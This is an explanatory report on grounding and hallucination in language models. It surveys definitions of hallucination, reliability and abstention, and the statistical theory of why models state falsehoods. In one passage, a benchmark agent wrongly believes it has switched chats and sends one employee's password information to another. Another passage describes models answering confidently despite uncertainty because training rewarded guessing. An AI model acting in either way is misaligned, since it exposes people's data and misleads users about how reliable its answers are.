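# Grounding and Hallucination: How Far Generated Content Loses Reliability Without an External Referent

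## What does it mean for generated text to have a source or referent?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its most widely used form is the large language model, which runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems answer questions about people, places, laws and medicines in fluent prose, but some of their output is false or has no source a reader could consult. Researchers call such output hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. The usual remedy is grounding, or tying the output to a source that supports it.

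A source is a document, image, record or tool result that someone can check a statement against. A referent is the thing in the world that a word or picture is about. For example, the referent of "Quebec" is a city on the St. Lawrence River, and a book by the city's founder is a source for its early history. A statement can have a referent but no source at hand, as is usually the case when a chatbot has no documents or search tools. It can also lack a referent, as when a chatbot recommends a book that nobody wrote.

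### How a language model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This process repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

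If *x* is the request and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the single steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

This formula has no term for truth. The model produces a true sentence when the true continuation is also a probable one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the same question can produce different answers because the choice of token usually has a random element.

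The probabilities depend on the model's context and on its parameters, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. Llama 3.1 405B, the textbook's example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Once training ends, a user's question doesn't change the parameters. It becomes part of the context, along with the developer's standing instructions, any documents or images, and the answer so far. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the space for all this to a working memory, distinct from the training data. In current Claude models it holds up to a million tokens. Its contents are lost when the conversation ends, unless another program saves them and puts them back.

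### One fact, from event to output

In 1608 the French navigator Samuel de Champlain sailed up the St. Lawrence and began to build at Quebec. His account, *Voyages of Samuel De Champlain*, reproduces the royal trading commission of 7 January 1608 and gives the dates of his crossing, which left Honfleur on 13 April and arrived off Tadoussac on 3 June. Lumen Learning's *Introduction* to Champlain, a page of free course material, reprints the passage in which he reaches Quebec on 3 July and looks for a place to build. That passage gives the day and month but not the year, so a reader has to find the year elsewhere in the record. Champlain wrote some of the account well after the events, since he refers to "the late King" Henry IV, who died in 1610. His editor infers that he wrote the opening pages near the time of publication in 1613.

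Historians, encyclopedists and many websites then repeated the date, and many of those web pages are now training data. Developers of open language models train them mainly on Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of web snapshots, and add curated material such as Wikipedia and books, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Makers of closed models do not publish the details. During training, the model predicts each token of this text in turn. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in similar contexts and other tokens less probable. One page about Quebec changes the parameters very little, but thousands of pages that mention Quebec, Champlain and 1608 together shift them in the same direction.

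When someone asks a trained model what year Champlain founded Quebec, its parameters give 1608 a high probability, and the program prints it. It can do this without consulting any page about Quebec. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" and says they keep no copies of the training text. That description is right about how the system works, but it can mislead, because models sometimes output long passages of their training text word for word.

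An answer of this kind is called closed-book because the model draws on what training stored in it, with no documents or tools. For an open-book answer, the model can also use documents, search or other tools. The closed-book answer still has a causal link to the world. If Champlain had waited a year and built at Quebec in 1609, the date in his book, the encyclopedias and the web pages would be 1609, and the model's output would very probably be 1609 too. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper, explains more generally that people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside the model. But a reader who sees only "1608" on a screen can't inspect any part of this chain, and has to find a source independently to check the answer.

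The link also varies in strength. If a hamlet's founding date appears on only one parish web page, training on that page may have changed the model's parameters too little to affect its answer. The model will still assign probabilities to possible years, and the most likely year may reflect only when neighbouring villages grew up. For an event later than the training data, there is no link. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date. Information about a town's incorporation in March 2026 could reach the model's answers only through the context window.

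### Three kinds of support

A closed-book answer relies only on information the model absorbed in training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, calls this information parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. It can be very good, but it contains no reference to the pages it came from, and a well-supported date looks the same as a badly supported one.

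A source available when the model answers affects the output through the context window. The user may paste in a document, or software may fetch passages relevant to the request and add them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model may also output a search command, which another program runs, adding the results to the context. In each case, the model still predicts tokens. A page that gives 1608 as the founding date makes "1608" a more probable continuation, often even when the parameters alone would have made another year more likely.

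The mechanism does not guarantee that the output will agree with the page, or that the page is right. Output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied source and factual if it agrees with the world, and it can be faithful without being factual. For example, Champlain wrote in his book that the sea enters the lake in the middle of Cape Breton Island from both the south and the north. His editor notes that the southern passage does not exist and that Champlain corrected the error on his map of 1612. A chatbot that summarised the passage accurately would be faithful to its source but wrong about Cape Breton.

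A person can also look the date up after the answer is complete, or a program can search for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program for the OLMo models, whose full training data of 3.2 billion documents is public. The program finds the longest stretches of a finished answer that appear verbatim in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. In the paper's example, it marks the statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open the training document and often follow it to the original web page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a similar case, a short biography of Celine Dion in which the words "Born on March 30, 1968, in" match training text.

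Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as a citation, because a matching document may not have caused the output and may not support it either. Words can mislead out of context, and some web pages are unreliable. Methods exist for estimating which training examples influenced an output, but they take too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. A causal path does run from Champlain's landing to the printed "1608", but nobody can currently retrace such a path in full for any single answer. Checking afterwards also leaves the answer unchanged until a person or a program acts on the result, whereas RAG changes what the model writes.

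Calling an answer "ungrounded" therefore doesn't specify what support it lacks or how much. A model that answers "1608" closed-book has no source in its context, but thousands of pages in its training data support the date. A closed-book date for the hamlet may have almost no such support. An open-book answer can cite a page about a different Quebec, and a closed-book answer that an archivist later confirms can end up better supported than an open-book answer or an unconfirmed closed-book one.

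### Two senses of grounding

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "grounding" to ask a different question. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five uses of the word, of which two matter most here. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to a thing in the world. For example, the word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably a map of Paris does too. Epistemic grounding connects expressions to information in a knowledge base. The other three uses concern how words connect to the senses, how words connect to other words, and how two speakers make sure they have understood each other.

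Semantic grounding is the broader term for whatever connects a system's words to the things they stand for. "Grounding" alone here means evidential grounding, which is support for what the words assert. This is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, but narrower, because it requires a source that someone can check, whereas they allow that facts stored in a model's parameters might count.

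MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, suggested diagnoses of blood infections by searching a store of rules and facts. A doctor could compare its suggestion with the stored rule, so the suggestion had evidential grounding, whether or not the program's symbols meant anything apart from the doctor's reading of them. A closed-book answer that Champlain founded Quebec in 1611 illustrates the semantic sense. The answer has no source and is false, but it could not be false about Quebec if the word had no connection to the city. Whether the model or only its human readers supply that connection is a question for theories of reference.

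### Claims, reliability, calibration and abstention

We compare answers by counting claims. A claim is a single statement in an output that can be judged on its own as true, false or undecidable. The sentence "Champlain founded Quebec in 1608 and died on Christmas Day 1635" contains at least two claims. A claim about what he ate on the morning of his landing is undecidable if no record survives.

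Suppose two chatbots, A and B, have identical parameters, and each gets the same ten questions about founding dates without access to any documents. On seven of them, the model's confidence in its most likely answer is about 85 per cent, and six of those seven answers are true. On the other three, its confidence is about 33 per cent, and one of the three answers is true. Chatbot A answers every question, while Chatbot B replies that it does not know whenever its confidence is below 50 per cent.

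| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 7 |
| True claims | 7 | 6 |
| False claims | 3 | 1 |
| Reliability (true claims as a share of claims made) | 70% | 86% |
| Abstention | 0% | 30% |
| True answers as a share of all ten questions | 70% | 60% |

Reliability is the share of a system's claims that are true, and the example shows why it should be reported with the abstention figure. B makes one false claim where A makes three, but B also leaves out a date that A got right. Ranking the two by correct answers out of ten would put A first. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes the same trade-off in research on abstention, where accuracy rises on the questions a model answers but falls over the whole set. If B's threshold were raised to 90 per cent, it would make no false claims, but it would be useless because it would answer nothing.

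Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Both chatbots are well calibrated, since about 85 per cent of the confident answers and a third of the doubtful ones are true, though in practice ten questions would be far too few to establish this. They differ only in how they use their confidence scores. If the model had put 95 per cent on all ten answers, it would have been overconfident and B's rule would never have applied. The usefulness of a threshold therefore depends on how accurate the scores are. Even with good calibration, some errors will be above the threshold, as B's one false claim was.

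Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a scale from 0, where the system answers fully, to 1, where it declines entirely. Replies that admit ignorance and then offer a guess fall in between. The paper also counts refusals based on safety or values as abstention. Those refusals are not evidence that the system lacked support for an answer, so a fair count of "I don't know" should exclude them.

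### The thesis to be tested

The thesis is that output without an external referent is less reliable. This is more useful if "referent" is read as "source". It then means that a model's claims are true less often when no document, image, record or tool result outside the model supports them. In the strict sense, a referent is the thing a claim is about, which would limit the thesis to claims about invented books, people and places. It would exclude a wrong date for Quebec, because that claim is still about a real city.

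This could be true in more than one way. Missing sources might lower reliability for every kind of claim. They might barely affect the accuracy of dates that thousands of pages repeat, but greatly reduce it for the hamlet's date. Or the share of true claims might hardly change, while readers lose the means of telling true claims from false ones, a real loss that the reliability figure doesn't measure.

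The claim that generated text is less reliable without an external source could be wrong. A model that abstains when its confidence is low might be as reliable without sources as another is with a search engine, though it would answer fewer questions. Bad sources might introduce as many errors as good ones remove. Some claims, such as the result of a multiplication, can be checked by working them through, without an outside document. Simply comparing answers that used sources with answers that didn't proves little, because people may look for sources when the question is hard. The cleanest comparison puts the same questions to the same model with and without a source, and counts abstentions as well as errors.

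## What counts as a hallucination?

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that seems real but has no outside stimulus. In computing, the word first had a positive meaning, as Ji, Lee and colleagues explain in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). Image-processing programs "hallucinated" useful detail when they sharpened a blurred picture or filled in a missing patch. Researchers later used the word for faults, such as captions that mention objects missing from a photograph and text that departs from its input. Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination or a correct answer can depend on the definition used.

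### Output that departs from its input

Translation researchers used "hallucination" narrowly. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Related studies looked for small changes to an input sentence that made the translation lose all connection with it. In one example that Ji and colleagues reprint, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls came out as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". Ordinary mistranslations didn't count, though nobody had set a measurable boundary between them and hallucinations. The definition didn't depend on whether the output was true, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

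In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the word "hallucination" to parts of an output. They called a summary hallucinated if any run of words in it was unsupported by the article, even if those words were true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations. They paired each of 500 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries from four neural systems and with the article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist. Three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common.

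By this standard, the four systems hallucinated in 73.1 to 79.3 per cent of their summaries, and the journalists in 76.9 per cent. The journalists' sentences introduced the articles and often contained facts that the rest of the text didn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed without checking that these sentences were true. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to fact-check the systems' hallucinated summaries, and found that over 90 per cent of the added material was wrong. The systems are long obsolete, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the journalists' score shows why a count of unsupported statements can't be treated as a count of false ones.

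One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A system outside the main comparison added the correct year, 2016, and a nonexistent Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin in the same sentence. Both additions were hallucinations under the definition, but Maynez and colleagues argued that background knowledge, such as the year, is acceptable in a summary if it is accurate and makes the summary better.

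### From the source to the facts

The same paper distinguished two kinds of hallucination, and the survey by Ji and colleagues helped make the distinction standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey's example is a summary stating that China had started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article did not mention China. The statement could be true, but a reader can't tell from the article alone.

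Ji and colleagues treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and keep factuality separate, but they note that the "source" varies by task. In summarisation the source is the article, when a program turns data into prose it is a table, and in much of the research on question answering it is world knowledge. When the source is world knowledge, faithfulness and factuality are the same thing.

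This mattered once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying any document. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for non-factual statements and unverifiable inventions. The correct "2016" that counted as a hallucination in 2020 no longer counted under this usage.

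Other researchers kept both standards under one name. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a widely cited division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with instructions, context or logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, use three categories. A summary that changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas conflicts with the input. An answer that names Adam Silver as NBA commissioner and later calls him Stern conflicts with its own earlier text. An answer that gives the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal conflicts with the facts. To keep the standard clear, they also count everything unverifiable as a conflict with the facts, but concede that this includes harmless output such as an idea for a research paper.

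### Training data as the standard

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues against mixing hallucination with factuality, and defines hallucination as inconsistency with either the input or the model's training data. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it was not a hallucination because it matched the training data. If a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the model answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the Games.

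This definition separates inventions from outdated knowledge because they have different remedies. Training a model to abstain when it has no information prevents inventions but doesn't update its knowledge of the Olympics, whereas supplying a recent document does. A single score for both problems makes it hard to tell which remedy worked.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and test for missing knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. Their rule is also lenient, since a claim with any support in the training data doesn't count as a hallucination, even if it's a myth repeated from a single bad web page.

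HalluLens also redefined "extrinsic." The word had meant that the supplied source could not verify a statement, but HalluLens uses it to mean that the statement is inconsistent with the training data. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use the new meaning but credit it to Ji and colleagues, whose survey gives the old one. Two papers can therefore report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" that measure different things.

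### Actions and confident errors

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an agent's action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the instructions, to the record of earlier steps or to what the screen shows. In one case, an agent had to message two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. It failed to open the chat with Mark, and the screen still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent proceeded as if it had switched and sent Mark's information to Mike. An action that is merely wrong, such as pressing a random button in an unfamiliar program, does not count as hallucinated. *AgentHallu* (2026) has a broader scheme, with 14 types of hallucination in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and dealings with people, which together cover most of the ways an agent can fail.

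*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to incorrect answers given without any expression of doubt. By this definition, answering a question about Quebec with "I'm not sure, but maybe 1611" would not be a hallucination, because the reader can see that the answer needs checking. The researchers found that only 35 per cent of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

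The distinction is useful to readers, but the paper's labelling rule doesn't quite implement it. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model many times, with different wordings and settings. If every answer is wrong and at least one expresses uncertainty, they label the question as a case of uncertainty, even if the original answer was confident. This may be reasonable for studying a model, but not for judging the answer a user received.

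### Support and truth

Most of these disagreements involve two separate questions, whether the supplied source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | An article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary repeats it. | A document dates Google's founding to 2001, and the answer repeats it. The real year is 1998. |
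| **Not supported by the source** | An article omits the year of the London mayoral election, and the summary correctly adds 2016. | With no document to go on, a chatbot describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist. |

The Google example adapts one from Hajji and colleagues, in which the model answers "1998", contradicting its source document. That answer is true but unsupported, as is "2016", which adds to its source without contradicting it.

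Nearly everyone accepts the Ebola summary and rejects the imaginary bookshop, at least if the chatbot describes the shop without hedging. The definitions differ over the other two cells.

| Definition | Is an unsupported truth a hallucination? | Is a copied falsehood a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, Ji and colleagues | Yes | No, if the source is the supplied document |
| Non-factual or unverifiable statements only | No, if someone can verify it | Yes |
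| *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* | Yes, if it departs from the input | Yes |
| HalluLens | Yes, if it departs from the input | No |
| Kim and colleagues, with a true answer key | No | Yes, if stated without doubt |

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt the HalluLens definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, so when a model has documents to work from, they count a factually correct statement as hallucinated if those documents don't support it. False statements copied from a source matter more to someone using a chatbot with a search engine, because a system that accurately repeats unreliable web pages can misinform its users and still have a hallucination rate of zero under a source-based definition.

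### A definition with adjustable parts

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to reconcile these views by making the standard part of the definition. The paper appeared in December 2025, with a revision in June 2026, and its lead author is not the Liu of *OLMoTrace*. Anyone who calls an output a hallucination must first specify three things:

- The reference world, *W*, is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally it consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction and rules for which combinations are allowed. It can be an article, a database or a chess position with the rules of chess.
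- The view function, *V*, selects the part of that world available to the model for a given input *x*.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source prevails when two disagree.

A truth function then gives each claim *c* one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c)\in\{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

If *C(y)* is the set of claims in an output *y*, the output hallucinates when at least one of them is false:

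$$\exists\, c\in C(y)\ \text{such that}\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

This last condition does not include the view function. In one of the paper's examples, a model without documents says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Its view is empty, but the answer is still a hallucination because the reference world contains the real winner, Jon Fosse.

The paper opens with a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if *W* is the passage, which gives him an address, but correct if *W* is the real world. The answer "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite verdict in each case. We can also keep *W* fixed, containing both the passage and general knowledge, and change only *P*. The model's reply is then a hallucination if the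 passage takes priority and correct if general knowledge does.

A second example uses an article about a company, TechCorp, that reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. The chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems for the shortfall. The model's summary gives the right revenue but says that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. Liu and colleagues check the summary only against the article, so they mark the revenue claim true and the other two false.

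Suppose that TechCorp later issued a corrected filing with revenue of $2.4 billion. If *W* includes the filing and *P* ranks it above the article, "exceeded expectations" becomes true, but the $2.1 billion that the model copied correctly becomes false, so the summary still contains a hallucination. If *P* ranks the article first, the original verdicts return. A one-line summary saying only that TechCorp exceeded expectations would be correct under the first ranking and a hallucination under the second.

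The older definitions are then special cases. Summarisation researchers use the article as *W*, and fact-checkers use the world. Using the training data as *W* gives roughly the HalluLens verdict on the Tokyo answer. Liu and colleagues accept that nobody has a complete record of the world for open-ended questions. They recommend a bounded, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, which means testing agreement with a stated reference instead of absolute truth. They also accept that conflict policies can be subjective, but reply that evaluators already choose one, usually without saying so.

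### How many claims does an answer contain?

The definition depends on dividing an output into claims, but the paper gives no procedure for doing so. Liu and colleagues count three claims in the TechCorp summary, two of them false, for an error rate of 67 per cent. The first sentence could also count as a single false claim, since its revenue figure is part of a false statement about expectations. That would leave two claims, both false, and a rate of 100 per cent. Adding the true claim that the company faced supply problems to the original three would give a rate of 50 per cent. The summary contains hallucinations under every count, but the percentage of false claims depends on how the evaluator divides the text.

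Judging whole outputs avoids that problem but penalises longer ones. If each claim has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, about 10 per cent of five-claim answers contain a falsehood, compared with 64 per cent of fifty-claim answers. A developer could lower the measured hallucination rate just by making answers shorter.

Liu and colleagues reply that every evaluation of free text has to decide which claims to judge, and that their framework at least makes the decision explicit. They add that evaluators must preserve hedges, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true". The framework covers "X is 70% likely" but not vague hedges such as "X is likely true". The reply is fair, but it means that two laboratories can use the same *W*, *V* and *P* and still report different rates.

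### What happens to "unknown" claims?

For Liu and colleagues, only false claims make an output a hallucination. In another of their examples, a model says that Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, has two million people. The retrieved document gives no population, so Liu and colleagues mark the claim unknown. The output is still a hallucination, because it also names a capital and the document says there is none. If the population were its only claim, the output would not count as a hallucination. The survey by Zhang and colleagues would count the invented population as one, because nobody can verify it.

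The same gap affects the definition's claim to include earlier definitions. Maynez and colleagues count the unsupported "2016" as a hallucination, but an article that doesn't give the year cannot make "2016" false, so the definition treats it as unknown and therefore acceptable. The TechCorp example avoids this by stipulating that the article is a complete account of events, so an evaluator can treat missing information as false. Without that stipulation, Smith's praise would arguably be unknown too, since she could have blamed suppliers and praised her staff in the same speech. But the framework can count "2016" as a hallucination only by adding the same stipulation, which would label a correct date false.

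The group's own benchmark is stricter about missing evidence than the formal definition. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simple game maps, chess positions and records of computer sessions, where a program has access to the full state of the world. Of its 529 questions about computer sessions, 107 test for "uncertainty overclaim", a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient. By that description, a lucky guess would count as a failure even though it matches the reference world. This fits the formal definition if a definite answer is read as also making the false claim that the evidence settles the matter, but the definition doesn't require that reading.

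It is safest to report false claims and unsupported claims separately. In this report, "hallucination" means a claim that is false or unsupported by the standard being applied, and that standard is given with each figure.

### Does "inaccurate world modelling" describe the output or its cause?

Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that a user can observe. They exclude planning errors, where an agent understands the situation but chooses badly, and incentive errors, where a model answers confidently despite internal uncertainty because training or instructions encouraged it. Under this definition, an agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but not if it sees the right buttons and ignores its instructions. The definition is narrower than MIRAGE-Bench's, which includes disobeyed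 instructions.

But the formal condition applies only to the output. If one model names Murakami because its parameters favour the wrong winner, and another does so because training rewarded confident guesses, both have made the same false claim, so both hallucinate. The paper's prose description would exclude the second. Liu and colleagues concede part of this when they say that a model with an excellent internal representation could still hallucinate through overconfidence, and that one with a poor representation could avoid it by abstaining.

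They answer a related objection, that hallucination is mainly a failure of calibration, with the example of an agent that has missed a button on a web page. If the agent admits that it doesn't know how to proceed, it makes no false claim but still fails the task. This shows that abstaining can't correct a mistaken understanding of the page, but not that every false claim comes from such a misunderstanding.

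The results from HalluWorld also suggest that hallucinations have more than one cause. On the game maps, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 0.4 per cent of questions about what was directly visible and to 25.3 per cent of questions that required working out the effects of actions. Both kinds of error count as hallucinations in HalluWorld, although the second kind could come from faulty reasoning about a map the model had read correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that different hallucinations arise from distinct kinds of failure.

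The paper offers a more defensible reading of "inaccurate world modelling", in which the "world" is the one the output implies. A sentence naming Murakami as a Nobel winner implies a world in which he won, and anyone can check that against the Nobel records without examining the model. This makes the definition usable, but "inaccurate world modelling" then only means that the output makes a false claim, and explaining why it does so requires separate evidence.

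## Why do models state falsehoods when they lack support?

Models repeat some of the mistakes in the web pages they are trained on, but a model trained only on true sentences would still produce false ones. The fullest account of why comes from Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who developed it with colleagues in a series of papers between 2023 and 2026. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false output, which excludes lucky guesses and "I don't know".

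### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Arbitrary facts cannot be worked out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because it had good reviews. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, follow from rules, so a model that has learned the rules can get them right without having seen them before.

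Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, rewards only prediction. The model then uses what it learned to generate text, which is a different task. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting text well, but if a program writes whole sentences by following the same probabilities, most of the lunches it describes will be made up.

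Kalai and Vempala chose assumptions that favour the model. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the world never changes, and that no user asks a misleading question. If a model must hallucinate even under these conditions, errors in the data are not the only cause. They concede that some features of real text, such as documents with several facts, might make hallucination rarer than their result implies.

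### Estimating what the training data left out

The argument depends on an estimate of how many facts the model never saw. Alan Turing devised a way to make this estimate from the data, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose four of ten documents report fact A, three report fact B, and the other three report facts C, D and E, one each. Three of the ten documents report a fact that appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 30 per cent chance that the next document will report a new fact.

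This works because if we remove one of the ten documents at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine don't contain its fact. In a large collection, adding or removing one document hardly changes this chance, so the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next document's fact is new. That chance is called the unseen probability mass, or missing mass.

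If 20 per cent of the arbitrary facts in a model's training data appear only once, about 20 per cent of the arbitrary facts in future text will be absent from the training data. If the model's output matches real text in this respect, about 20 per cent of the arbitrary statements it generates will also be absent from that data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

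Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

- $\widehat{MF}$, the "monofact" estimate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, *n*.
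- Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for statements differ from the frequency of those statements in real text.
- The third term compares the number of true statements of the relevant kind with the number of plausible false ones.
- The last term allows for chance error in the Good–Turing estimate.

For example, with a monofact estimate of 20 per cent, miscalibration of 2 per cent, a million falsehoods for every fact, and 100 million documents, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0007, or 17.9 per cent. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated program that memorises the facts it has seen and sometimes adds a random unseen statement. Its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact estimate, so no general proof could give a much higher minimum.

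The bound also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this assumption, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. A looser version of the bound allows some unevenness. But *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about frequencies, the error term grows with the size of the training data, and the bound falls to zero with enough documents.

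"Calibrated" here refers to how often the model writes a statement, not to the usual sense of how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Chatbot B in the earlier example was calibrated in the usual sense but not in this one, because it often replied "I don't know", which people who write about founding dates seldom do. Despite its title, the paper states that its result does not make hallucination inevitable.

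### Generating is at least as hard as judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 paper's argument to other kinds of error. It also covers questions from users and answers such as "I don't know", which the 2023 paper did not. It compares writing a valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors. The judging test is an equal mix of valid texts, drawn from the training distribution, and errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, since it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of texts that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

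$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the share of the model's own output above the threshold with the share of real text above it.

The factor of two comes from considering the two possible judging mistakes separately. The first is to rate an error above the threshold, which means the model generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors. The second mistake is to rate valid texts too low. A calibrated model gives low-rated texts, as a group, about the same total probability as they have in real text. Each valid text in that group has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together the valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest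 of the group's probability must go to errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model assigned too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements.

### A birthday example

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

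Suppose that 80 per cent of questions about birthdays concern people whose birthdays appear many times in the training data, and 20 per cent concern people whose birthdays never appear there. The model always gives the right date for the first group. It has no information about the second group's birthdays, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

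In the judging test, the model gives each date for an unknown person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the true ones. True dates for unknown people make up 10 per cent of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.10. The model's output matches real text at the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or 19.5 per cent. The actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9 per cent. It falls just short of 20 per cent because a random date is occasionally right.

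If the model instead answers "I don't know" for everyone in the second group, it makes no errors. The judging score doesn't change, but δ rises to 20 per cent because the model now often writes something that the training text doesn't contain. The bound falls below zero, so it no longer requires any errors. The theory's main limitation is that a model without support has to make false statements only if it also has to write what people would have written.

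Kalai and colleagues also prove a version that needs only a count of the training data. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If the answers are arbitrary, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

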